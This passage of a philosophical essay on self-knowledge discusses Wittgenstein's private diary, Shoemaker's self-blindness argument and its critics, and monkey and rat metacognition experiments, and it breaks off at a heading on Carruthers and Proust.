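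The argument doesn't need the verification principle, whether or not Wittgenstein accepted it. Kenny answered objections like Thomson's by pointing out that the diarist must know what "S" means even to think falsely that something is S. We have to know what an entry says before we can ask whether anyone could verify it. Kenny also argued that the diarist can't know what "S" means if he might have misremembered his definition, but this brings back the doubt about memory. The argument is safer if it stops earlier, at the claim that nothing about the diarist's act of attention makes one later use of "S" correct and another incorrect. An opponent who denies that claim must explain what about the act makes the difference.

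### A rise in blood pressure

Wittgenstein later gives the diarist a use for his sign. The diarist discovers that whenever he has a particular sensation, a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now tell that it is rising without using the instrument. Wittgenstein remarks that even if the diarist regularly misidentifies the sensation, it makes no difference. He compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it controls a machine but is only an ornament.

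Suppose the diarist has written "S" on twenty days, and his blood pressure rose on all of them. On ten of those days he felt a throbbing and on the other ten a tingling, but he took these to be the same sensation. His entries are still a perfect guide to his blood pressure. If the difference between the throbbing and the tingling affects nothing else, "S" works just as well as it would if he had correctly identified a single sensation.

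The Stanford entry concludes that the manometer gives "S" a public meaning. The sign could mean "the sensation of my blood pressure rising", or just "my blood pressure is rising". On either interpretation, using the sign correctly does not depend on the sensation's hidden nature.

However, these two interpretations give the entry different correctness conditions. Suppose the diarist drinks a lot of coffee and has the usual sensation while his blood pressure stays level. The entry is wrong if "S" means that his blood pressure is rising, but right if it means that he has the sensation that usually goes with a rise. We can't tell from a single manometer which of these he means, or whether he had the sensation without the rise or only thought he had it.

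More outward connections would help. Suppose the throbbing fades when he lies down but the tingling doesn't, and a cold cloth relieves the tingling. Confusing the two now matters, because if he mistakes the tingling for the throbbing, he will lie down and feel no better. If he lies down on the day of the coffee and the sensation fades as usual, we have some reason to say he was right about the throbbing, although his blood pressure was level. Wittgenstein's claim that a mistake "does not matter in the least" holds only because his example gives the sensation a single outward connection. With several connections, a report can disagree with one measure and still be correct, just as a perceiver can be right about a man's height although the image on her retina has shrunk.

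So the outside measure provides a standard for the sensation only when it is one of several measures. It makes any difference between sensations irrelevant unless that difference has further consequences.

In a well-known example, Wittgenstein imagines a community in which everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box. The contents could differ from box to box or keep changing, and a box might be empty. If people still have a use for the word "beetle", he says, it isn't the name of the thing in the box, which plays no part in how they use the word.

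This conclusion depends on the beetles having no effect on what their owners say. If an owner would have talked differently had the box been empty, then the contents do bear on how people use the word. Likewise, the diarist would not have written "S" or lain down if he had not felt the throbbing. Wittgenstein doesn't say that pain is a fiction either. Asked whether pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it, he answers that no difference could be greater. He argues against the idea that "pain" gets its meaning as a label for a private object, and says that on this model the object "drops out of consideration as irrelevant".

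### Crying and saying that it hurts

Wittgenstein suggests how people might learn the word "pain" without labelling a private object. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, which he comes to use where he would have cried. Wittgenstein describes this as teaching the child "new pain-behaviour". He denies that the word "pain" therefore means crying. The verbal expression of pain, he says, replaces crying and does not describe it.

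Some philosophers have developed this into the view that "I am in pain" expresses pain, as a groan does, and doesn't describe anything. This explains why we don't ask someone who says it how she knows, and why it would be strange for her to say that she thinks she is in pain but might be mistaken. A groan can be sincere or faked, but it can't be false. If "I am in pain" is just a more articulate groan, then this self-report has no correctness condition.

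The passage about the child doesn't go that far. In the German text, *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, Wittgenstein writes that the expression doesn't describe *es* ("it"). This pronoun is neuter, so it refers to *das Schreien* (the crying) and not to *Schmerz* (pain), which is masculine. He is denying that the child who says "it hurts" is describing his own crying. Elsewhere he does warn that "describe" may mislead us when we talk about sensations, but he does this by asking us to notice the differences between "I describe my state of mind" and "I describe my room". He doesn't say that only the second is a description.

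The simple expressive view also has trouble explaining ordinary reasoning. A patient may say, "If I am in pain tonight, I'll take a tablet." She isn't expressing pain, because she may feel well when she says it. That night she says "I am in pain" and concludes that she should take the tablet. Her reasoning is valid only if "I am in pain" means the same both times, so its meaning can't consist in expressing a present pain. If a nurse then writes "the patient is in pain", the note is true or false, and the nurse seems to be saying just what the patient said.

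Dorit Bar-On argues in *Speaking My Mind* (2004) that an utterance like "I am in pain" can be like a cry and still be true or false. She calls such utterances avowals, and distinguishes the act of making one from the sentence it produces. The act can express the pain itself, as wincing does, and the speaker need not first observe her pain and form a judgement about it. The sentence says that the speaker is in pain, so it is true if she is and false if she isn't, just like "she is in pain" said by someone else. Bar-On applies the same account to beliefs, so "I believe it is raining" may express the belief itself.

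Avowals can therefore be sincere and false. A nervous dental patient may cry "that hurts!" when the drill has only made a noise near her tooth. Her fear has produced a cry that pain normally produces. She isn't lying, and perhaps she isn't misreading any evidence either, but if she felt no pain, what she said was false.

Bar-On's view is more plausible than the simple one for this reason, and it allows an avowal to both express a state and report it. It doesn't by itself show that avowals are reliable. Someone who says "ouch" at every slight bump, whether or not it hurts, isn't tracking her pain, just as the woman who always answers "fine, thanks" isn't tracking her health. When pain causes an avowal, the avowal is grounded in the pain. Philosophers such as Sydney Shoemaker and Crispin Wright have looked for a closer than causal connection between our states and what we say about them.

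In *The Private Language Argument*, Coelho (2009) discusses C. W. K. Mundle's accusation that Wittgenstein was a kind of behaviourist who in effect reduced talk of sensations to talk of behaviour. Bar-On's version avoids this accusation because a sentence that is true only if the speaker is in pain can't be about her wincing.

### Sensations with causes and effects

Unlike S, toothaches are connected to things other people can observe. Decay and cold drinks bring them on, they make people hold their jaws and avoid chewing on one side, and anaesthetics stop them. Because of these connections, adults can teach a child the word, and someone can use it wrongly. The diary argument gives no reason to deny that "I have toothache" has a correctness condition. It also doesn't require anyone to check each report or any one outward sign to be infallible, so someone may have a toothache and hide it so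 well that nobody ever suspects.

The diarist may have been closer to this position than he realised. Suppose that he kept his calendar for a year before he bought the manometer, and that a monitor he wore for other reasons recorded his blood pressure all along. The record shows a rise on every day marked "S" and on no others. He had no criterion during that year, but his entries matched the rises in his blood pressure before he discovered the connection. A follower of Wittgenstein can accept this and say that the sensation was never private in the relevant sense. That answer saves the argument, but the argument then rules out only reports of states that nobody else could ever connect with anything, and we have no clear example of such a state.

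A match isn't enough for correctness, since a flushed face may match anger perfectly without reporting it. Wittgenstein says that a note has a function and that "S" so far has none. If the diarist comes to rely on "S" to decide when to rest, his entries gain a function, and one made on the wrong day will fail to serve it by misleading him, though he may never discover the failure. Psychologists rely on connections of this sort when they compare people's reports with outside measures, and so could anyone interpreting the parrot's "hungry".

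The argument holds up better against very fine comparisons. A woman may insist that today's headache feels exactly like one she had in March and different from one she had in May. All three had the same causes, felt equally severe, responded to the same tablets and led her to do and say the same things at the time. If her brain was in a different state in May, that difference could make her comparison correct. If nothing differed except, supposedly, the feeling, her having concentrated hard on each headache doesn't explain what would make the comparison correct.

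## The man who cannot introspect his own beliefs

The diarist could attend to his sensation but had no settled way of saying what it was. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker imagined a man called George with roughly the opposite problem. George is rational and knows what a belief is, but he can find out what he believes only in the ways other people can, for example by watching what he does. Shoemaker called this condition self-blindness. In essays from 1988 and 1994, he argued that nobody could have it, and that introspection is therefore not a kind of perception.

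A tree can exist when nobody is looking at it, and a person can seem to see a tree that isn't there. If we learned about our beliefs by something like perception, we would expect that beliefs could likewise exist unnoticed and that reports about them could be wrong. Shoemaker thought that having a belief and knowing that one has it are too closely connected for introspection to work this way.

### An inner sense and its two conditions

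Shoemaker (1996), in *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, begins with two opposed pictures of the mind and accepts neither. On the Cartesian picture, the mind is transparent to itself, so every mental state reveals itself to its owner. On the other, mental facts are as independent of introspection as physical facts are of perception. Shoemaker calls the account of introspection that goes with this second picture the broad perceptual model. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, quotes its two conditions, which amount to the following:

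- the causal condition: our mental states cause our beliefs about them;
- the independence condition: our mental states exist independently of our knowing about them introspectively, and even of our having any mechanism for doing so.

The model is broad because it doesn't require an inner eye or inner pictures. Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) explains that Shoemaker had already rejected a narrower model in which we inspect mental objects. A round coin can look elliptical, but nobody thinks that being aware of a headache involves a second sensation of how the headache appears.

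Shoemaker's independence condition covers only half of what independence means for self-reports, because it leaves open whether someone can sincerely report a belief she doesn't have.

Blind people are as rational as anyone else and understand that there are things they can't see. If we had a mechanism for detecting our own beliefs, it too could presumably fail and leave the rest of the mind intact, which would produce someone like George. Nobody seems to have found a clear clinical case, but Shoemaker claims there couldn't be one. A soldier who doesn't notice the pain of a wound until the battle is over isn't self-blind, because he has only missed one pain. A dog that lacks the concept of belief isn't self-blind either.

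### What George would say

Shoemaker argues that George would not give himself away by saying, "It is raining but I don't believe it is." We might expect him to say this when he can see that it is raining but his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such remarks seem absurd to assert, even though they aren't contradictory, since it often rains without my believing it. According to Shoemaker, George is rational enough to see the absurdity, so he will avoid saying such things.

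If someone asks George whether he believes it's raining, he can answer by looking out of the window, as Evans said we all do. If he has only a hunch about where his lost keys are, he can say "I believe they're in my office", as anyone might. He may even volunteer his beliefs. If he is about to take the long way round because a bridge is closed, he can work out that someone who believed the bridge was closed would do this, and that it would help his passenger to know.

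So nothing George says or does distinguishes him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, quote Shoemaker asking how we can be sure "that self-blindness is not the normal condition of mankind". Shoemaker thinks it better to conclude that George isn't self-blind, and that we never managed to imagine a man who was.

A second argument concerns changes of mind. *Rationalism* (2015), an MIT seminar handout, presents Shoemaker as arguing that a rational person removes conflicts among her beliefs, and must know what she believes to do so. One could object that this adjustment might happen automatically. The handout suggests the reply that deliberate steps, such as running another experiment, make sense only if she has beliefs about her beliefs. But an experimenter may be thinking only about what she is testing, as Weiss's superdog Arthur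 may have thought only about metal and fire.

### Is George only pretending?

Shoemaker considers the objection that George's puzzlement might reveal that he can't introspect his beliefs. If the evidence showed that it was raining and his behaviour showed that he didn't believe it, he would be tempted to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." Shoemaker replies that the evidence can't conflict in this way, because the evidence about what George believes must include his evidence about the weather. If that clearly indicates rain, it also suggests that he believes it is raining.

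Byrne and Paul describe a case in which the evidence does seem to conflict. The cat has come in wet and rain is forecast, but I am leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. If I saw someone else do this, I would conclude that she didn't believe it was raining. Shoemaker would have me add that I possess the evidence of the wet cat. But to possess that evidence I must at least believe that the cat is wet, and if I am self-blind, I am not entitled to assume I know that I believe this.

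They also ask why George's behaviour shows that he has self-knowledge, when he may just be very good at faking it. Even if he has it, the rest of us may get ours differently. People with red-green colour-blindness use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green", so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798, but we don't infer from their success that people with normal sight lack colour vision.

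Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George has third-person evidence about his beliefs that Shoemaker overlooks, and Kind thinks this evidence can explain why George avoids Moore's absurd sentences. George may therefore know what he believes and still be self-blind.

This is right about some cases. George can reason that he is standing at a window, that people at windows usually notice rain, and that he therefore probably believes it is raining. He could reach the same conclusion about a neighbour at the next window. But as Smithies points out in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, we can know what we believe even when the belief makes no relevant difference to our behaviour. Suppose someone asks George whether he believes that Lisbon is west of Madrid, and nothing he has ever done depended on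 it. He can answer by thinking about the map. The fact that Lisbon is west of Madrid is no evidence that George in particular believes it, so he isn't treating himself as he would treat a neighbour.

George's answer about Lisbon therefore counts as introspective, since he doesn't arrive at it by observing himself from outside. So Shoemaker may well be right that a rational man with the concept of belief couldn't be self-blind. But George's belief about Lisbon existed before anyone asked about it, would have existed even if he had never learned the word "believe", and causes him to answer yes. His report can satisfy both the independence condition and the causal condition even though he has no inner sense.

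### Distinct existences

David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who defended the inner-sense view in the 1960s, thought of introspection as one part of the brain scanning another. He held that the scan and the state it scans are "distinct existences", a phrase he took from David Hume, so each can occur without the other. He later gave the example of a lorry driver who "comes to" on a long journey and realises that for some time he hasn't been aware of what he was doing. The driver must have seen the road, or he would have left it, but he wasn't introspectively aware of seeing it.

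On Armstrong's view, a self-report can be correct or incorrect, and it is fully independent of the state it describes. A man can have a belief that the scanner fails to detect, and a faulty scanner can cause him to report a belief he lacks. It should also be possible to disconnect the scanner without affecting his rationality. Armstrong need not find this absurd, because the man could still answer most questions about his beliefs the way George does.

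Parrott defends a similar separation without Armstrong's scanner, and is willing to grant that self-blindness is impossible. He sets out Shoemaker's argument in three steps:

1. If our mental states and our beliefs about them are wholly distinct, self-blindness is possible.
2. Self-blindness isn't possible.
3. So our mental states and our beliefs about them aren't wholly distinct.

Parrott rejects the first step. Two things can be distinct even if certain individuals can't have one without the other, because the explanation may lie in the individuals. The Notre Dame guide compares this to the fact that, necessarily, any human being who is short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. We learn nothing about human nature from this, because we put the limit into the description. Shoemaker likewise describes George as rational and having the concept of belief, and one of those features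 might explain why he can't be self-blind.

Parrott argues that a rational person must have some access to her beliefs that doesn't depend on watching her behaviour. Suppose I notice that I keep checking my locks, walk home quickly and glance over my shoulder. This is good evidence that I believe my neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it is unsafe. If I could learn about my beliefs only in this way, I would have to treat them as I treat my blood pressure, as facts about me that might not respond to my reasons. But a rational person who says that she believes something takes herself to believe it because there are good reasons to.

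Now suppose the neighbourhood really was dangerous, but over several years it becomes safe. I notice the change and say it's safe if anyone asks, yet I still look over my shoulder and fit extra locks. Parrott thinks I may still believe that the neighbourhood is unsafe. If so, I am sincere but wrong when I say "I no longer believe it's unsafe". He also describes an academic who believes that degrees from his own university are far better than others, but wouldn't discover this belief even if he thought carefully about the question.

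It seems reasonable to call a glance over the shoulder a habit or prejudice rather than a belief. This seems less reasonable for the academic if he consistently rejects better candidates from elsewhere and expects his own university's graduates to do well. His decisions and expectations fit together as they would if he believed his university was superior, and his denial is only one piece of evidence that he doesn't.

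Parrott also discusses Timothy Williamson's argument about gradual changes. Suppose a woman is waiting for a friend, and her confidence that he will come falls slowly all evening. At some point she stops believing he will come, but the change is too small for her to detect. If she says just before that point that she believes it, her report is true, but she would probably say the same just after it. Her true report could easily have been false, so it doesn't track her belief closely enough to count as knowledge, even if the belief caused it.

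### Beliefs that contain beliefs

On constitutive views, a belief and the belief that one has it are not wholly distinct. Matthew Boyle holds that believing it is raining and believing that one believes this are the same state under two aspects. Shoemaker's view is more complicated and draws on functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a pain because of its typical causes and effects.

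Suppose a brain state plays the role of the belief that it is raining. Shoemaker calls this state the belief's core realization. It can play that role only because it is suitably connected to the eyes, the muscles and other parts of the brain. The core together with these connections is the total realization. He suggests that a belief and the belief that one has it could share a core, with the total realization of the first being part of the total realization of the second. If so, George's belief that it is raining, together with his rationality and his concept of belief, would already amount to his believing that he believes it, and the first belief would not have to cause a separate second one.

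According to the MIT handout, Shoemaker concluded by 2009 that nobody can falsely believe that she believes something. He took apparent examples to be cases of contradictory beliefs. If I say that I believe my neighbourhood is safe but keep fitting locks, then on his account I believe both that it is safe and that it is unsafe, so my report is true. But if I add, "and I don't believe it's unsafe", I say something false on the same account. Even if he is right about reports of having a belief, reports of lacking one can be sincere and mistaken.

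Shoemaker's view also allows a belief to exist without any belief about it, for example in a dog or a small child. Belief on this view is not representation-dependent in Mandik's sense, although no one can sincerely judge that she has a belief without having it. Boyle's identity view also rules out having a belief without a belief about it, at least for the creatures and beliefs it covers. On both views, "I believe it is raining" still has a correctness condition, since a liar can say it falsely and other people can be wrong about whether the speaker believes it.

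Parrott mainly objects that constitutive views make ordinary mistakes hard to explain. Their defenders must either say that the mistakes concern some other kind of state, or list the conditions under which the connection holds. If the states are distinct, we can say that tiredness or distraction sometimes prevents us from noticing what we believe. This seems the better explanation for long-standing beliefs like the academic's. Shoemaker's view is more attractive when someone has just thought a question through and announces her conclusion, since it is hard to see what she would need to detect.

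### Knowing that one sees

In *Introspection as a (limiting) case of perception*, Giovanni Merlo (2025) defends the comparison with perception for seeing, hearing and bodily sensation. He says that his account can't explain how someone knows that she believes that 2 + 2 = 4, because no suitable perceptual experience accompanies the belief. The account therefore doesn't explain George's knowledge of his beliefs, but we can still ask whether George could be self-blind about what he sees.

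Merlo's model is a row of eggs that starts with a brown one and ends with a white one. Anyone who sees their colours and has the concept of one thing being darker than another can know by looking that the first egg is darker than the last. She doesn't need another sense for this, and Merlo argues that she doesn't infer it either. If she learned that odd lighting had misled her about the exact colours, she could still reasonably judge that the first egg was darker. Merlo calls this perceptual free-riding.

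Merlo thinks that knowing what one sees is similar. When I see that the sky is clear, my experience justifies me in believing that it is clear. If I have the concept of seeing, the same experience also justifies me in believing that I *see* that it is clear. Nothing can block the second justification without also blocking the first. A man with George's concepts therefore couldn't be self-blind about what he sees, yet Merlo still counts this knowledge as perceptual. If Merlo is right, Shoemaker can't infer from the impossibility of self-blindness that introspection isn't a kind of perception.

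A person can still be in a state without knowing it. A toddler can see that the sky is clear without the concept of seeing, and someone might persuade me that my eyes aren't working when they are. Merlo therefore says that self-knowledge meets Shoemaker's independence condition.

Pain is harder for Merlo to explain. He suggests that when my foot hurts, I may be perceiving that something is wrong with it, and that I know I feel pain by relying on this perception. But perception can mislead me. A white poker under red light can give me an experience just like that of seeing a red one. Kripke argued that pain can't mislead me in this way, because anyone who has an experience just like that of being in pain is in pain.

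Merlo answers that pain is a limiting case, as a circle is a limiting case of a polygon. When I look at a glowing poker, judging that it is hot is riskier than judging that it is red, since someone may have painted it. Judging that it is red is riskier than judging that it looks red. The justification a pain gives me for thinking I am in pain lies at the end of this scale, where the risk is zero. Some philosophers doubt this. In a familiar example, someone tells a student at an initiation that a razor is about to cut his neck, then touches him with an ice cube, and for a moment he thinks he is in pain. Merlo prefers not to rely on such cases because they are controversial.

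Even if Kripke is right, only judgements that rest on a real pain are guaranteed to be true. The dental patient who cried "that hurts!" at the noise of the drill had no pain to justify her judgement, and it was false. So Kripke's point is compatible with pains and reports of pain being fully independent.

Shoemaker argues that self-blindness about pain is impossible too. We would have to say of the self-blind man that "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him", which Shoemaker regards as nonsense. But a dog with a thorn in its paw seems to mind the pain without believing that it is in pain. So the absurdity may show only that a pain must bother whoever has it, not that he must believe he has it.

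The word "perceptual" can also mislead. In *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection*, Kriegel distinguishes a functional sense of the word from a phenomenological one, and thinks we have strong reasons to call introspection perceptual only in the phenomenological sense. Introspecting could feel like perceiving even if the states we introspect depended on our introspecting them.

### Intentions and best opinion

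In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Crispin Wright asked a similar question about intentions. Careful people with a good tape measure agree on a man's height because he is that tall. Wright suggested that, in the right conditions, a person's opinion about what she intends may instead help determine what she intends.

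The idea is that, under good conditions, a woman called Ann intends to go to the cinema if and only if she judges that she does. We can't define good conditions as whatever conditions would make her right, because by that definition her opinions about anything, including height, would also be right under good conditions. We must also be able to say what the conditions are without first knowing what she intends. We can easily require that she is attentive and understands what an intention is. But she must also not be deceiving herself, and it is hard to explain what that means except as not being wrong, because of some motive, about what she intends.

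Wright's solution was to presume that people are not deceiving themselves until there is evidence that they are. Suppose a man says every January that he intends to learn Italian. The first time, we take his word for it. After ten years without opening a book, he has given us reason to doubt that he intends it, however sincere he is. His report about his own intention can therefore be correct or incorrect.

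Whether Ann's report is independent depends on how we interpret Wright. Parrott takes him to be describing how we treat what people say about themselves. People's states and their opinions about them could then still be wholly distinct, and the reports may be fully independent. But if Ann's opinion helps determine her intention, then in good conditions she has no already settled intention to detect, and her report is at most partly independent.

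That stronger idea fits some cases. If Ann hasn't thought about her evening and says "I'm going to the cinema" when a friend asks, she may be making up her mind as she speaks. But suppose she has already bought a ticket and booked a babysitter. When the friend asks, she confuses the days and says she has no plans for tonight. She seems to be wrong about an intention that is already guiding what she does. Wright could say, perhaps rightly, that she wasn't attentive enough for her opinion to count. But the natural reason for discounting it is that it didn't match an intention she already had.

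### Thoughts that guarantee their own truth

Burge drew attention to judgements about oneself that can't be wrong, such as "I am thinking that water is wet." To think this, I must think that water is wet, because that thought is part of the larger one. The smaller thought doesn't have to cause a separate report, which might misdescribe it. Similarly, writing the sentence "This sentence contains the word 'water'" makes it true.

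Burge used such thoughts to answer a worry about anti-individualism. If what I think depends partly on my surroundings, it may seem that I have to investigate them to know what I am thinking. Suppose someone moves a sleeping woman to a planet whose lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. After she has lived there for years without noticing, her thoughts about "water" may come to be about the new liquid. But her judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" will still be true, because it contains the thought it reports, so any change in what that thought is about also changes the judgement.

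The guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover "I believe that water is wet", because I can think that water is wet without believing it. It also doesn't cover reports about what I was thinking a minute ago or whether I am anxious.

An ordinary fact about the thinker still makes the judgement true, and that fact isn't representation-dependent. If a friend guesses that I am thinking about water when I am thinking about lunch, she is wrong. When I am thinking that water is wet, she and I can both judge that I am, and the same fact makes both judgements correct, although only mine was guaranteed to be correct. My judgement lacks minimal objectivity because making it makes it true, but the fact it reports is as objective as the one my friend tried to guess.

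A judgement can also be bound to be true without making itself true. Nobody can judge falsely that 7 + 5 = 12, because it couldn't have been false, but 7 + 5 would have been 12 even if nobody had ever judged that it was. Conversely, on the stronger interpretation of Wright, Ann's opinion about her intentions can be wrong, yet her holding it sometimes helps to make it true. So to tell whether a self-report's correctness depends on an independent fact, we need to know what makes the report true when it is true, not just whether it could be false.

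### "It is like this"

Some philosophers think certain judgements about experience contain the experience itself. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, describes someone who sips wine and judges that the taste is like *this*, where "this" refers directly to the taste she is having. The taste serves as its own label, as a word does when we quote it. Mckilliam quotes David Papineau's claim that in such a judgement "there is no real room for me to be wrong". Terence Horgan and Kriegel have defended a similar kind of infallibility, restricted to beliefs about what one's experience is like.

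This may seem no better than laying a hand on top of your head to show how tall you are. If the wine had tasted different, "this" would have picked out the different taste, and the drinker would have been just as right. A defender could compare "I am here". Anyone who says it is right, but a woman who says it in Paris says something that would be false if she were in Rome. The drinker's judgement may likewise attribute one particular taste to her experience, and someone else could be wrong about whether she has it. On this account, the judgement has a correctness condition, and the taste could have occurred without it. But she couldn't have made the judgement without having the taste, so the fact that it is correct doesn't show that she can tell one taste from another.

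Mckilliam notes that not everyone accepts that we have concepts of this kind. Many more accept that people can be wrong once they classify their experiences or describe them to others. If the drinker says that the wine tastes metallic, or just like the one she had last week, she is comparing the taste with others and could be wrong.

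## Animals that decline a memory test

A rhesus monkey can decline a test of its memory for a picture. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) gave two monkeys this option before they saw the test. If they declined mainly when they had forgotten the picture, then an animal that has no words for memory, and perhaps no idea of being wrong, might still indicate the state of its memory correctly or incorrectly.

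At the start of each trial, a monkey saw a picture. The test, after a delay, was to pick out the same picture from among others. Hampton had lengthened the delay until the monkeys did better than chance but still made mistakes. At the end of the delay on two-thirds of the trials, the monkeys could take the test and get a favourite reward if they were right, or decline it and get a less attractive reward for certain. On the remaining third, they had to take the test.

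The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take. Suppose a monkey remembers six pictures in ten and otherwise guesses among four. It will be right on seven forced tests in ten, because one guess in four succeeds. It will do no better on the tests it accepts if it declines at random, but it will get all of them right if it declines exactly when it has forgotten.

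Hampton also ran some trials without showing a picture, so he knew, without relying on the monkey's response, that it had nothing to remember. The monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test on these trials. They also declined more often after long delays than after short ones. Griffin, in *Animals know more than we used to think*, a commentary published with the study, compares their choices after 15 to 30 seconds with their choices after two to four minutes.

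### Declining without consulting one's memory

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, remembering or perceiving. Hampton's later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes private from public ways of judging what one knows. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, which is a private way of judging. But if a friend asks a psychologist whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes without searching her memory for anything in particular. This judgment is public because her friend could predict her success about as well as she can.

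An animal could decline difficult tests by using cues that an observer could also detect. In 1995, J. D. Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it exchange the trial for an easy one. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which it often got wrong. It may have felt uncertain, or it may have learned that tones in that range seldom brought a reward. It tended to hesitate on these trials, so it could have used its hesitation as a cue. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because it had no strong tendency to press either of the others.

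Hampton's monkeys saw new pictures every day, so they couldn't have learned to decline tests of particular pictures. They also had to choose before the test appeared, when there were no answers to hesitate over and no other response to compete with declining. Hampton also considers whether the monkeys were attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, and recognised which from their posture or general arousal. He adds that this could explain the trials on which no picture was shown only if seeing a picture made the monkeys attentive.

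If that were so, declining would correlate with poor memory without depending on it, because inattention would cause both the poor memory and the posture that led the monkey to decline. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation, but he does so by ruling out alternatives, and his list of them may be incomplete. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, later tested six monkeys under a wider range of conditions to find out whether the animals were relying on learned external cues.

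### Rats that wait for water

An animal that declines a test gives no answer, so we can't compare its confidence with its accuracy on that trial. In *Neural Correlates, Computation and Behavioural Impact of Decision Confidence* (2008), Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues avoided this problem by having rats make a choice and then wait for a reward. The rats sorted odours into two categories, and odours nearer the boundary were harder to sort. Many cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired in the way expected from models of confidence. The rats were also willing to wait longer when, according to these models, they should have been more confident.

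Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, developed this method with ten rats. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right according to which seemed stronger. Water usually arrived between half a second and eight seconds after a correct choice. After a wrong choice, nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start another trial. The researchers occasionally withheld the water after a correct choice, so they could measure how long the rats would wait after both correct and wrong choices.

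Their model treats the rat's perception as a noisy estimate of how much of the mixture is odour A. The further the estimate is from 50 per cent, the more likely the choice is to be right. If *C* is the probability that it is right, the best time to wait is

*t* = *τ* × ln[*C*(1 − *kτ*) / ((1 − *C*)*kτ*)].

Here *τ* is 1.5 seconds and reflects how quickly the water tends to arrive, and *k* is the average rate at which the rat earns rewards. If *k* is 0.1 rewards per second, a rat with a 90 per cent chance of being right should wait about 5.9 seconds, and one with a 60 per cent chance about 3.2 seconds. If the chance is low enough, the rat shouldn't wait at all.

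The model also predicts, less obviously, that rats should wait longer after mistakes on hard mixtures than after mistakes on easy ones. If odour A makes up 80 per cent of a mixture, a rat will choose B only when noise pushes its estimate of A's share below 50 per cent. The estimate will usually fall only slightly below, so the rat should give up quickly. With a mixture close to even, the estimate can more easily end up well on the wrong side, so the rat should wait longer. As the mixtures became harder, the rats did wait longer after mistakes, and they waited less after correct choices.

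The rats waited for different lengths of time after the same mixture depending on whether they had sorted it correctly, so the wait didn't depend only on the mixture. They probably weren't judging by their own hesitation either, since they sniffed difficult mixtures for about as long as easy ones. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, a study of rats in another perceptual task, similarly found that waiting time reflected confidence much better than reaction time did.

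When Lak and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats still sorted the odours as accurately as before, but how long they waited no longer reliably matched their confidence. Armstrong would expect a similar result if someone's inner scanner broke and everything else kept working. But the orbitofrontal cortex also helps animals act on the outcomes they expect, so the rats may still have had a confidence signal that they could no longer use.

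These rats were judging odours they had just smelled, whereas Hampton's monkeys were judging whether they remembered. Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions*, gave rats a task closer to Hampton's, in which they chose from memory and also indicated their confidence.

### When a decline is a mistake

When a monkey declines a memory test, we can treat this as a report that it has forgotten, which is incorrect if it remembers. A monkey called Baker may often have made this mistake. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 1998, monkeys saw four shapes in succession, followed by a test shape, and could either indicate whether it was one of the four or decline the test. Baker was most likely to decline when the test shape wasn't one of the four, even though he was usually right when he answered those tests.

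We usually can't tell whether a particular decline was a mistake, because the monkey doesn't go on to take the test. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes an experiment by Frances Balcomb and LouAnn Gerken in which three-year-olds could skip items in a memory test but were later tested on those items anyway. The children did worse on the items they had skipped than on the ones they had accepted. If a child skips an item and then gets it right, she may have remembered it when she skipped it, or she may have guessed.

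However, a decline is also a decision about rewards. A monkey that remembers the picture might decline because it likes the certain reward almost as much as the other one, just as a person might turn down a bet she expects to win. Proust reports that people in memory experiments accept more or fewer tests as the payoffs change, but the items they are more confident about stay the same. It therefore seems better to apply the correctness condition to the internal signal that influences the decision. The decline is evidence about that signal, but only if we take the rewards into account.

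We can say that this signal, unlike a flushed face, reports something because the animal uses it to decide which tests to take or how long to wait, and loses rewards if the signal is wrong. Proust describes how such a signal could improve as the animal's brain compares the success it predicted with the actual result and learns which cues from its own processing to rely on. Adams and Maher objected that perceptual constancy can't respond to its own mistakes, but an animal that learns in this way can respond to errors in its signal.

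The signal can have the function of indicating the animal's own likely error even if the animal has no concept of error. There is some evidence in children that detecting likely error is separate from understanding what error is. Proust describes a study in which three-year-olds were good at deciding which trials to skip in a visual task, but this skill wasn't correlated with their performance on tests of understanding false beliefs.

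The correctness condition for a graded signal is less straightforward. If a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, one dry day doesn't show that she was wrong. Similarly, if a rat chooses wrongly and then waits a long time, its signal may still have been correct about the strength of its evidence. We would have more reason to call the signal incorrect if the rat always waited as though it had a 90 per cent chance of being right, but was right only 60 per cent of the time.

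### Carruthers and Proust

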